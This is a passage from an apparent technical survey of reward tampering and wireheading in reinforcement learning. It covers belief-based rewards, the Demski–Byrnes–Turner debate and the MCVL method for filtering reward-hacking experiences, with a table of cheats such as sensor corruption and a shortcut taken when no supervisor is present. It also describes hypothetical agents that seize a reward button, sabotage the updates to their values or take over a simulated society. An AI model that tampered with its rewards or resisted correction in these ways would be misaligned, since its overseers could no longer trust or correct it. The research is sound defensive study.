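Even an agent with no incentive to tamper needs beliefs that represent the task in order to do it. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track only things that might affect what the agent will see. In the gridworld, the fakes can fall off, so the model needs to know where the real diamond is to predict what the agent will see afterward. If the fakes were permanent and filled the whole view, the model could lose track of the diamond and predict just as well.

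The reward function can encourage the agent to check whether the diamond is in the goal area. Suppose it gives reward only when the model assigns at least a 95 percent probability to the diamond being there. An agent that is 70 percent sure gets no reward until a clear look raises its confidence to at least 95 percent.

The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by seeking out beliefs that the function misreads. Hibbard imagines a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. Computing it requires finding John Smith and his health in a model that didn't exist when the designer wrote the function, and the designer's description may match nothing in that model. Everitt and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs, so the beliefs are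 interpretable "at least in principle".

There has been some progress in practice. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or correct false claims in its own writing. The reward was the product of three scores. A frozen copy of the model gave two of them by judging in words whether a correction was legible and on topic. The third came from probes, small classifiers that read the copy's internal activations and estimate whether the correction is right. The full system produced 58 percent fewer false claims, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. The rest came from the system catching and revising claims as it wrote.

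When Prasad and colleagues used the probes' readings of the model's beliefs to choose among 256 candidate corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the model graded the candidates in words. Freezing the copy keeps the meaning of its activations fixed, however much the trained model changes. The trained model could still learn to write text that makes the probes inaccurate. Prasad and colleagues found that it learned the intended behaviour instead, but they acknowledge that more optimisation might change this.

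### What the labels really say

Those probes learned from labels that another language model supplied after searching the web. Labelled examples are an obvious way to find a concept that nobody can define in the model's own terms, and Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains what can go wrong with them.

Demski's example is a system that learns to build bridges. If it judges success with a classifier trained on camera images, it can fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add the video to the training set as a failure, but they can't think of every such trick in advance. If the classifier instead reads the state of the system's world model, a new trick should fail because the world model contains no bridge. If the world model changes, the designers can refit the classifier to the same labelled examples, which would also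 repair the reversed belief about the diamond.

The labelling also happened in the world, so a good enough model of the world will include it. Demski points out that the hypothesis "the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples of failure can't separate the two, because once people label a situation as a failure, it counts as a failure under both hypotheses. Separating them would take an example that people labelled both as bridge-building and as a failure, which nobody can provide.

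Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose people label 100 examples and get two wrong. The labelling hypothesis fits all 100. A learner that believes in bridges, and assumes that people make mistakes 2 percent of the time, gives those exact labels a probability of

$$0.98^{98} \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.000055$$

The learner therefore favors the labelling hypothesis unless it initially considered it about 18,000 times less likely than the other. A preference for simple hypotheses might be that strong. But with 1,000 examples and 20 mistakes, the required factor is 18,000 to the tenth power, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse. With perfect labels, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and the learner favors whichever it initially thought more likely.

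The same difficulty appears in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent learns its utility function from reward. A utility function based on the reward sensor's reading always fits the reward the agent receives, even if someone has tampered with the sensor. The paper suggests that designers might give such functions a prior probability low enough that they never matter.

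Demski suggests that people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. For instance, they could classify made-up cases, including worlds where bridges exist but nobody is around to label them. Such a world contains a bridge under the intended concept but not under the labelling hypothesis, so a person's answer can distinguish the two.

Demski isn't sure exactly how this would work. People can judge a case inside the system's model only if someone can explain that model in terms they understand, which is itself a hard problem. The bad hypothesis could also return in the form "whatever people say about the cases we show them, real or imaginary", which fits the new answers perfectly.

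Hibbard had proposed something similar in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. A first system, which takes no actions, learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. A second system has these modelled people explore an imagined future and rate it from 0 to 1. The modelled people have the values that the real people held when the second system began, so it gains nothing by making people easier to please. This removes the incentive to give people the drug that makes them content, at least if nobody would have approved of it beforehand. But the method requires a simulation of every person good enough to hold a conversation, and any errors in the simulations become part of the goal.

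### Learning values over beliefs

Model-free learning can't use a belief-based reward without giving something up, because the beliefs have to come from a world model. But the agent doesn't have to plan with that model. If $b'$ is its belief after the latest observation, it can learn values with nearly the same target as Q-learning:

$$y = R(b'; \theta) + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{old}}(b', a)$$

At each real step, the world model updates the belief once and the reward function scores it once. If the agent tapes a fake diamond to its lens, a good model's belief about the real diamond doesn't improve, so the reward doesn't increase. The agent still has to train the model, and the agent's stored values depend on how the model encodes beliefs. Each time the encoding changes, the designer has to refit both the values and the reward function.

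Much of the machinery already exists in DreamerV3 and its relatives, which learn values over latent states. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, they imagine a series of latent states $z_t$ with predicted rewards $\hat r_t$, and work backwards through the series to compute a target for each value:

$$V^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V^\lambda_{t+1}\right)$$

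With $\lambda = 0$, this is an ordinary temporal-difference target. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to rewards further along the imagined series. The agent in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) imagines 15 steps at a time. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) trains its values on both replayed real experience and imagined steps. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) fits its values to real returns before the policy starts to learn from those values. Once trained, such a policy can act without searching through plans.

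These agents have beliefs and assign values to them, but they still learn their reward from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that $\hat r_t$ comes from a part of the world model trained to match the rewards in that data. If fake diamonds raised those rewards, $\hat r_t$ would rise too. To prevent this, a designer would have to replace $\hat r_t$ with a trusted function of the latent state. This would be convenient in Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), because it learns its world model from video and actions before adding a reward model.

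Sommer and Schilling come closer to a belief-based reward. Their agent, RP1, receives no reward signal. It encodes an image of the goal as a latent state and uses temporal-difference learning on recorded behaviour to learn how many steps separate any other latent state from the goal. In one task, the agent has to reach a point in the next room, which may be close in a straight line but far away through the door. In the harder version of this task, a standard planner succeeded 13.3 percent of the time when it judged plans by distance between latent states, and 73.0 percent when it used the learned values. RP1, which also learns how to improve its plans, succeeded 99.3 percent of the time with 9 simulated plans per decision, compared with the standard planner's 9,000.

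RP1 still plans, and its goal is only as accurate as the world model's encoding. If a photograph held up to the camera produced the same latent state as the real goal, the learned values would be the same as if the agent had reached the goal. None of the three tasks in the experiments gave the agent a way to try fooling its camera like this.

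## Whether a learned reward predictor restores the incentive to tamper

Current-RF optimisation needs a reward function that the agent can run on imagined futures. A designer can write one that counts diamonds, but nobody knows how to write one for "leave the customer satisfied", and a person is too slow to score the imagined futures instead. A practical agent will therefore have to estimate reward from examples. The most plentiful examples are the rewards it has received, and an accurate predictor of those will predict high reward after tampering. An agent that plans with such a predictor seems to have the same incentive to tamper as the standard agent. The AI alignment researchers Abram Demski, Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner have debated whether it does.

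### Why agents will have to learn their reward functions

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that advanced agents with complicated goals must learn those goals. Descriptions of an ideal planner usually assume what he calls a "utility oracle", a built-in function that gives every possible state of the world a consistent score. Millidge imagines writing one for an agent meant to make as many paperclips as possible. If the function reads the agent's camera, the agent loses credit for its paperclips whenever it looks away, so it keeps watching them instead of making more. If the function reads the agent's internal picture of the world, the designer has to know in advance how a far more capable system will represent a paperclip. Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules fix what a position looks like, and a short program can determine who has won. But even in these games, strong programs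 use a learned estimate to evaluate unfinished positions.

A learned reward model can mislead a planner even if nobody tampers with the reward signal. The planner looks for the plan with the highest score, and some plans score highly only because the model overrates them. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 plans will then score about 2.5 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 3.9. Millidge calls this a subtler form of wireheading, though it is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the agent exploits the reward model without changing it.

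Millidge is still fairly optimistic. The reward model would learn by the same methods as the rest of the agent, so it should generalise about as well, and designers could correct it with more examples. He also expects that a planner that optimised too hard against its reward model would behave incoherently rather than pursue some alien goal. This last point is doubtful because, as a commenter objected, an agent can make coherent decisions with a broken utility function. For example, an agent whose utility function has come to depend on sensor readings has a consistent goal, the same one that led Ring and Orseau's agents to use the delusion box.

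### Two predictors that fit the same rewards

In the ten-step example, work earned a total of 10, while tampering earned 90 but was worth 0 by the original reward function. Suppose the agent has only ever worked, because the designers kept the reward mechanism out of its reach. Two predictors now fit its experience equally well. A task predictor estimates reward from how much of the task the agent will do, and a signal predictor estimates it from the numbers the mechanism will send. Both predict 10 for work, but for tampering the task predictor predicts 0 and the signal predictor predicts 90.

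If the agent gives the signal predictor a probability of $p$ and averages the two, tampering is worth $90p$. The agent therefore prefers to tamper once

$$90p > 10, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

It can be nearly 90 percent sure that the task is what counts and still choose to tamper.

*My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes the same ambiguity. A value function that assigns high value to reward signals themselves is "always trivially consistent with the reward history". Byrnes also gives the example of a penalty for lying, which looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Designers could punish the agent each time they catch it tampering, but a good signal predictor would predict those punishments too, and would still assign high value to tampering that nobody notices. Labels for a concept such as bridge-building are ambiguous in the same way.

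### Demski's case for direct access

Demski and Byrnes argued in the comments under that post. Byrnes had described an agent that judges its plans with a learned value function. Demski remarked that an agent that simulates whole futures could just add up the rewards if it had access to the reward function. Byrnes answered that it doesn't have that access, because in a complicated world it would have to predict things like whether a person will be pleased with what it has done.

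Demski replied that he was talking about how people should design agents. He argued that the agent should have direct access to the program that calculates reward, for the same reasons that favour observation-utility agents, and that "learning the reward function is asking for trouble". He added that hard-coding it is also asking for trouble.

An accurate predictor of the reward signal restores the standard agent's way of scoring, because the predictor's estimates change whenever the reward parameters do.

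### An agent that is unsure of its own utility function

Demski further argues that even an agent with the right utility function may find it too hard to compute. The agent could have a complete description of what people want and still lack the computing power to work out what that implies for a particular plan. It then has to estimate the answer, and its own decisions may give it information about the answer.

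His example is an AI that tries to do whatever an imaginary society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would judge best. The AI can't simulate this society, so it reasons that the society would want to understand the real world before making decisions about it, and would build a simulation that includes an exact copy of the AI. Suppose the copy could break out of the simulation and take over the society's deliberations. Because the copy does whatever the AI does, an AI that decides to take over can infer that the society would end up approving of something very easy to provide. This gives the AI a kind of control over its utility function, even though that function is only a definition and there is no signal to alter.

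Demski suggests that the AI should ignore how its choices affect its estimate of the utility function and count only their effects on the real world. A TI-ignoring agent similarly plans as though its actions could never change its goal. Demski warns that this picture is probably too neat and likely to be badly wrong somewhere. The example also depends on several unlikely suppositions. An agent with a learned reward model could influence its goal in a much more ordinary way, by changing the examples it learns from.

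### Reward as an editor

Byrnes replied to Demski that his agent judges plans with its current value function, not with the reward signal, which only edits that function afterwards. In the follow-up post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes the system as an agent with desires and a little demon that rewrites them. If the agent wanted something by 10 points and the reward turns out to be $-5$, the demon notices the gap and makes the agent want it less. The demon doesn't understand the world and uses crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived.

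Suppose the agent's current value function, $V_k$, assigns 10 to work and 0 to tampering, so the agent works. Tampering would yield a reward of 90, but that reward affects an update only after the agent has tampered. Byrnes therefore told Demski that his design is still an observation-utility agent and has no automatic incentive to wirehead. The agent might still come to want to wirehead if the edits happen to make it attractive.

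Byrnes gives some reasons why the edits might favour the task. Credit tends to go to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal comes slightly too late for that. Another reason is a "finders keepers" effect. A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and learns years later that certain brain signals accompany it. By then the idea of candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals attractive in their own right. If learning works this way, the task predictor has an advantage over the signal predictor because it is learned first.

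Demski thought all this sounded reasonable but called it "a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence would rule out the wireheading interpretation. He wanted a value function whose predictions are almost never catastrophically bad, a much stronger requirement than being right on average.

Byrnes shows in his reply that learning from reward differs from planning for reward, but he assumes that $V_k$ gives tampering a low value before the agent has tried it. His agent also learns a model of its immediate rewards. If that model has learned the signal predictor's rule, the agent may value tampering at 90 without ever having tampered.

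Byrnes's design also gives an agent a different reason to interfere, because one that understands the demon can see that its desires will change. Byrnes expects it to sabotage the demon by default, much as a TI-considering agent preserves its reward function. He calls the set-up "just awful", but studies it because he thinks that it could produce very capable agents and that people may build them whether or not it is a good idea.

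### What people do about drugs

Byrnes takes the human brain as evidence that such a system can foresee a large reward and turn it down. He thinks people learn a model of the world during their lives, while the brainstem and hypothalamus supply the reward that changes their desires. Most people have what he calls a weak wireheading drive. They would like to feel good, other things being equal, but not at the expense of everything else they care about, such as their children. Many understand that an addictive drug would be intensely rewarding, and avoid it for that reason.

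People often stop avoiding a drug once they try it. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes points out that people become addicted by taking drugs, not by learning that drugs exist. He expects a brain-like AI to respond the same way to a button that triggers its reward. After a few presses it would want more, provided it could see someone pressing the button and its other motives were weak. It would then work hard for whoever controlled the button, until it found a way to seize the button itself.

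People also interfere with their own future rewards for the sake of their present goals. Someone who wants to work may leave their phone across the room to make it less tempting. Byrnes treats this as a mild everyday case of manipulating the training signal, and he expects an AI with its own goals to interfere with its designers' corrections in the same way.

The comparison with brains is limited because human reward circuitry is hard to reach, and most ways of stimulating it do damage. Critics of the comparison add that evolution has had a long time to select against people who wirehead, and that societies work hard to discourage it. A program that can write to its own memory might face none of these obstacles. Experimenters removed them for rats by letting the animals stimulate their own brains with a lever, and some rats pressed it for 24 hours without eating, until they collapsed. Human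 restraint shows that a reward learner can refuse a reward it foresees, but it is weak evidence of how often an artificial one would.

Byrnes thinks designers could usefully copy another feature of the brain. When someone considers a plan, parts of the brain predict specific results, such as eating. The hypothalamus then gives the prediction of eating a positive weight if the person is hungry and a negative one if they are full. Successor features have the same structure. Byrnes likes this arrangement because a supervisor could change the weights immediately, even while the agent was partway through a complicated plan.

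### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes a related case about model-free methods such as PPO. It describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising a piece of trash and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press buttons, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it has come to care about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press, because a robot more inclined to press buttons would clear up less. A current-RF agent makes the same calculation, but it is designed to do so and the robot is not.

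Training favours robots that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If reward arrives exactly when the trash is in the can, training can't favour a robot whose goal is reward over one whose goal is to have trash in cans.

Q-learning provably finds the best policy for the reward it receives, which would include tampering, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so sensible agents won't explore this way and may never try tampering.

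How much this helps depends on how rarely the agent tampers by accident. In the ten-step example, the learner came to prefer tampering after three attempts. Those attempts would take 300 episodes on average if it stumbled on tampering in one episode out of 100, and three million if it did so in one out of a million. Designers can make accidents rarer by keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing the button would do to it. In the gridworlds where trained agents learned to tamper, the means of tampering was only a few steps away, so those experiments provide little evidence about agents in larger worlds.

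One objection is that "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not the policy it produces. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a built-in planner, and a policy trained with PPO could in principle learn to plan for reward. Turner accepts that some trained agents will care about reward, but expects this to be one of their weaker motives. A second objection is that an agent can have a reason to tamper even if it doesn't care about reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

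### Does it matter what the agent learns first?

Demski agreed with Turner that reinforcement learners aren't reward-seekers by definition. But he worries that if an agent does start to seek reward, no reward feedback can count against the mistake. An accurate model of the process that produces the rewards will always predict them at least as well as any other model of similar quality.

Turner answered that when rewards arrive may matter more than what they are for. Suppose the agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its training. When it later learns about reward, its love of diamonds already produces the rewarded behaviour, so training has very little left to change. Demski doubted this, though with low confidence. Some theory of large neural networks suggests that training behaves almost as if every hypothesis were present from the start, in which case the order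 of the evidence hardly matters. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner replied that the argument proves too much, because an agent that cares about diamonds could find out about its training and set its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could change what it cares about.

A toy model supports each of them under different conditions. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) studies an agent that chooses among a few actions, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of action $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the agent's current average reward. Training changes the agent's preference $\theta_i$ for an action in proportion to

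$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If two actions share the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely gets bigger updates, and its lead keeps growing. This is Turner's situation, where the task and the signal have always coincided and the motive that came first keeps its advantage.

Geodesic's researchers also consider an agent that can either do a task honestly, succeeding 80 percent of the time for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns 1. If the hack starts out unlikely enough, the agent learns the honest method first, then switches to the hack with enough further training. According to the formula, if the agent uses the hack with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and is otherwise honest, $\varepsilon$ grows at a rate of about $0.4\,\varepsilon^2$, so the time until the hack takes over is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Making the hack 10,000 times rarer delays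 the switch about 10,000-fold but doesn't prevent it.

That calculation uses average updates, but a real agent learns from a limited number of attempts. If it never happens to use the hack, training won't reinforce the hack. In Geodesic's simulations with small samples, however, some agents happened to use the hack early on and learned it from starting points where average updates would have prevented them from learning it.

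Varied training may weaken the advantage of motives learned first. A robot trained only on trash can do well by caring about trash, but an agent trained on mazes, sonnets and trash would need a separate motive for each. A desire for reward would help with all of them. Turner mentions this possibility himself. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores it with another toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still win if training is diverse enough. Neither model shows how quickly this would happen in a real network.

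### Observations that would decide between them

Much of the disagreement depends on what the predictor learned from. If its data include tampering and the inflated rewards that followed, Demski is plainly right, and a more accurate predictor makes the problem worse. If the designers scored every example with a trusted function, including recordings of tampering, the predictor has learned to give at least those kinds of tampering a low score. The uncertain case is a predictor trained only on honest work. Researchers could freeze such a predictor and have it score imagined futures in which the reward signal doesn't match whether the task was done, for example one where the agent finishes the job but the reward mechanism is switched off. If the scores follow the signal rather than the task, the incentive to tamper is already present, and the researchers have found it without letting any agent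 tamper.

One such result might be luck. According to the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, on the blog Cold Takes, anyone who expects training to produce some goal other than reward should predict in advance which goal it will be, such as approaching purple objects, and be right many times.

Byrnes's reply depends on whether the agent keeps learning after it tampers. To test this, researchers could make an agent tamper a few times in a sealed environment and then split it into two copies, one that keeps learning from the rewards it receives and one with a frozen value function. If only the learning copy goes back to tampering, the problem resembles addiction, and designers can address it by keeping tampered experience out of training. If both go back, the value function favoured tampering from the beginning. Freezing the value function permanently would be a poor remedy,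 because designers could no longer correct it and a planner would keep finding unfamiliar situations that the function scores wrongly.

An agent that can't foresee tampering will tamper only by accident. If it can foresee tampering, it might pursue the reward, turn it down as many people turn down drugs, or interfere with the updates to protect its current values. Researchers could let an agent learn how its reward mechanism works without letting it use the mechanism, then offer it a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner has since said he would be proved wrong by a system that came out of ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to seek reward, and that both chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the signal itself.

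The same test could settle the argument about the order of learning by comparing an agent that learned the task before it knew about the mechanism with one that knew about the mechanism from the start. Language models are poorly suited to be the first agent because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now gives this as a reason he thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. OpenAI has given language models a version of the choice in this test, by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing while its user or developer prefers another.

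Even if an agent clearly preferred reward, its motive would be uncertain, because it may want reward only as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted that its answers fitted nearly any interpretation. A preference for the task wouldn't be conclusive either, because an agent that wants to keep its present values could choose the task every time and still disable the updates. Researchers would also have to check what the agent does to the reward mechanism.

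## Checking each experience before a model-free agent learns from it

A Q-learner comes to prefer tampering only after it has tampered a few times and learned from the rewards that followed. A designer could therefore control which experiences the agent learns from, without restricting its actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does this by applying current-reward-function optimisation to learning itself. Before learning from a suspicious experience, the agent predicts how its behaviour would change and scores the change by its current standards.

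The method (MCVL) wraps around an existing model-free learner that keeps a replay buffer. Opryshko and colleagues used DDQN (a form of Q-learning with neural networks) in gridworlds and TD3 for simulated robots.

### Two forecasts and a comparison

The agent has a value function $Q_\theta$ and a reward model $R_\psi$, which learns to predict the agent's rewards. The agent first trains both on a seed set of experience that contains no hacking. It then acts as usual, and each step produces a transition, which consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. MCVL handles each transition as follows.

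1. It compares $r$ with the prediction $R_\psi(s,a)$. If they differ by less than a threshold $\delta_r$, the transition goes straight into the buffer.
2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and gives each $l$ training updates. One copy trains on the buffer alone, and the other trains on the buffer plus the new transition.
3. It runs each copy's policy $k$ times, for $n$ steps each time, in a model of the environment, and scores the results.
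4. If the copy that saw the transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition goes into the buffer. If it scores lower, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment.

The real agent then does one ordinary training update on its buffer. MCVL scores a single run much as a planner scores an imagined future:

$$\hat{r}_0 + \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat{r}_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat{Q}_n$$

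Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward model's prediction for step $t$, and $\hat{Q}_n$ is the value function's estimate for the state and action that the run ends on. A policy's score $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the average over its $k$ runs. The check scores both copies with the real agent's $R_\psi$ and $Q_\theta$, which stay frozen during the check. A copy that has learned to tamper may assign tampering a very high value, but its own estimates don't affect its score.

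In the ten-step example, suppose an agent that has only done honest work tampers by accident and receives a reward of 10 that its reward model didn't predict. The copy that trains on this transition learns to tamper. If the frozen reward model assigns 0 to a tampered episode, that copy scores 0, the copy that didn't train on the transition scores 10, and MCVL discards the transition. If the reward model has instead learned to predict the tampered reward, it may assign 90 to tampering, and MCVL keeps the transition.

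MCVL needs the forecasts because an unexpected reward can be harmless. Opryshko and colleagues show this with a game called Box Moving, in which the agent moves up and down a corridor and pushes a box in an arrow's direction by stepping on that arrow. The designers want the box to go up. In one version, a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and an agent that keeps returning to it also keeps stepping on the down arrow. In another version, the cell is at the top, where collecting the reward doesn't interfere with the box. MCVL rejected the harmful transitions in the first version and accepted every transition in the second. A simpler filter that discarded every surprising reward never reached the best performance, because it also discarded useful experience.

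### How accurate the scores have to be

Write $J_*(\pi)$ for the return that a policy would earn under the intended reward. Opryshko and colleagues call the scoring $\epsilon$-accurate if $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $J_*(\pi)$ for every policy under consideration, including both forecasts. Let $\pi^+$ be the forecast with the new transition and $\pi^0$ the one without it. If learning from the transition would lower the intended return by more than $2\epsilon$, then

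$$\hat{J}(\pi^+) \le J_*(\pi^+) + \epsilon < J_*(\pi^0) - 2\epsilon + \epsilon$$
$$= J_*(\pi^0) - \epsilon \le \hat{J}(\pi^0)$$

so $\pi^+$ scores lower and MCVL rejects the transition. The same argument in reverse shows that MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the intended return by more than $2\epsilon$. Between those limits it can make either mistake.

With an exact model of the environment and enough runs, the error is at most

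$$\epsilon = \left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\right)\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

The reward model's largest error is $\epsilon_R$, and the value function's is $\epsilon_Q$. Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the highest possible return is 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$, and suppose $\epsilon_R = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_Q = 2$. With $n = 30$, the setting for most of the gridworlds, $\epsilon$ is about 1.2, so a transition could lower the return by up to 2.4 and still pass the check. With $n = 3$, that limit would be about 3.7, because the score would depend more on the less accurate value function.

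These errors are measured against the intended reward, and the maximum is taken over all states and actions. The reward model therefore has to be nearly accurate even in tampered states, which are deliberately left out of the seed set. If it predicts a reward of 1 in a tampered state where the intended reward is 0, $\epsilon_R$ is at least 1 and the guarantee is useless in this example. Opryshko and colleagues don't claim that a small $\epsilon$ is always achievable, but they expect the real margin to be tighter than $2\epsilon$ because the same networks score both forecasts from the same starting states, so many of the errors cancel.

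### Seven tasks with a way to cheat

The experiments used four gridworlds and three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with a different way to get reward without doing the task.

| Task | How the agent can cheat |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Collect 5 from a faulty cell while pushing the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is there to penalise it |
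| Tomato Watering | Step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Hold a robot arm in a small region for 15 steps to receive 50 |
| Ant | Run fast and hit the ground hard, which corrupts a motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run fast with the front of the body very low, which corrupts a speed sensor |

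Opryshko and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. They compared MCVL with the ordinary learners, with an "Oracle" that trained on the intended reward, and with a frozen policy that stopped learning after the seed data. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards. MCVL's final performance on the intended reward was comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks, although MCVL never saw that reward. Its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The frozen policy did much worse on the robot tasks, so the agent needed to keep learning after the seed data.

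On three of the gridworlds, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the Oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that the agent had an easier start because it rejected transitions that would have sharply changed its behaviour.

The forecasts have to cover enough updates to show what the agent would learn. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the policy did change, the reward model and value function had already learned to score the hack highly. Discarding a rejected transition worked better than replacing its reward with a large penalty. The penalties stayed in the buffer and stopped the copies from learning the hack, so later checks couldn't detect it.

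Some failures came from changes that look trivial. Raising the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but it made the networks' reward predictions inaccurate, so detection became less consistent. Removing two walls after the seed training also made rejection less reliable. In early trials with short runs, a policy that stood still and hacked could beat an honest policy that had to cross several low-reward states before reaching a good state.

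### Freezing the reward model instead

A much simpler defence, relabelling with a learned reward function, matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks. Opryshko and colleagues dropped the check, froze the reward model after the seed training, and used its predictions in place of every reward the agent received.

The simpler method failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of its ten seeds ended below the Oracle's worst seed while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison isn't fair because MCVL benefited from a special transition model that the simpler method didn't use. In Ant, one run exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its intended performance collapsed.

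So only one task gives clean evidence that the check was necessary. For a designer with good seed data, freezing the reward model is probably the better thing to try first, since freezing requires no forecasts or transition model. MCVL is more useful when the seed data have gaps, because its reward model keeps learning from transitions that pass the check.

### The price of a check

Each check takes $2l$ learner updates and $2kn$ simulated steps. In Absent Supervisor, $l = 5{,}000$, $k = 20$ and $n = 30$, so one check costs

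$$2 \times 5{,}000 = 10{,}000 \text{ updates} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 20 \times 30 = 1{,}200 \text{ steps}$$

compared with a single update for a transition that needs no check. On HalfCheetah, with $l = 10{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, a check costs 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps.

The method is practical only because most transitions skip the check. Training took 135 minutes per seed instead of 75 on Reacher (1.8 times as long), 206 instead of 68 on Ant (3.0 times), and 272 instead of 65 on HalfCheetah (4.2 times). If an update during a check takes about as long as a step of ordinary training, the extra time on HalfCheetah is enough for about 160 checks in a million steps.

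The threshold that saves this time can also let small hacks through. On HalfCheetah $\delta_r$ was 2, so a hack that added 1.9 to the reward at every step would pass unchecked and could gain 1,900 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The reward model would then learn to predict the extra 1.9, and a slightly bigger hack could pass next. The hacks in the experiments were much less subtle, with a bonus of at least 230 per step on HalfCheetah.

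A forecast that takes less compute might allow more checks. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate how one training sample affects an agent after many later updates, without training the agent both with and without that sample. They use the estimates to filter training data. However, the estimates are first-order, and the proof of their accuracy assumes smoothness. That assumption may not hold here, because discovering a hack may change a policy abruptly.

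### Clean data and a model of the world

Without seed training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving. A little seed training was enough: some runs avoided hacking after 100 steps, and all ten did after 300, mostly before the agent had learned the best policy. But the seed data have to be clean. In the gridworld experiments, they came from versions of the environment without the means of cheating, which a designer can build only by knowing what to remove. For the robots, Opryshko and colleagues used random movements, which were very unlikely to trigger the hacks. Random movements would be less useful for a task such as cooking, where they would seldom produce anything worth rewarding. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations or simpler tasks as other sources.

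Clean data also can't fix a reward function that was wrong from the start, like the one in CoastRunners.

MCVL also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. In nearly all the experiments, it scored its forecasts with the environment's true dynamics, which aren't available in real settings such as a kitchen or a city street. It used a learned model only in Box Moving, where a small network trained on 50 episodes of random movement was enough for MCVL to match the Oracle. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it only has to rank the non-hacking policy above the hacking one. Whether learned models can do this in more complex environments remains untested.

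In Tomato Watering, accurate predictions of what the agent will see would make things worse. A model that predicts the view from the bucket shows a field of watered tomatoes, and the reward model gives that field a high score. MCVL worked there only with a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' actual condition, which the researchers supplied. Belief-based rewards have the same requirement.

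The complete system is therefore only partly model-free. The agent's ordinary updates are unchanged, and once trained it acts as fast as any other Q-learner because it doesn't simulate anything. But to decide which experiences to learn from, the agent needs a transition model and a reward model that can score imagined states, which are the main parts of a planner. A planner simulates futures before every action, whereas MCVL does so only during training, after a surprising reward. A designer with an accurate simulator could also use it for planning, so MCVL makes most sense when decisions must be quick or when the model is good enough to rank two policies but too crude for planning every action.

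### Learning as a kind of self-modification

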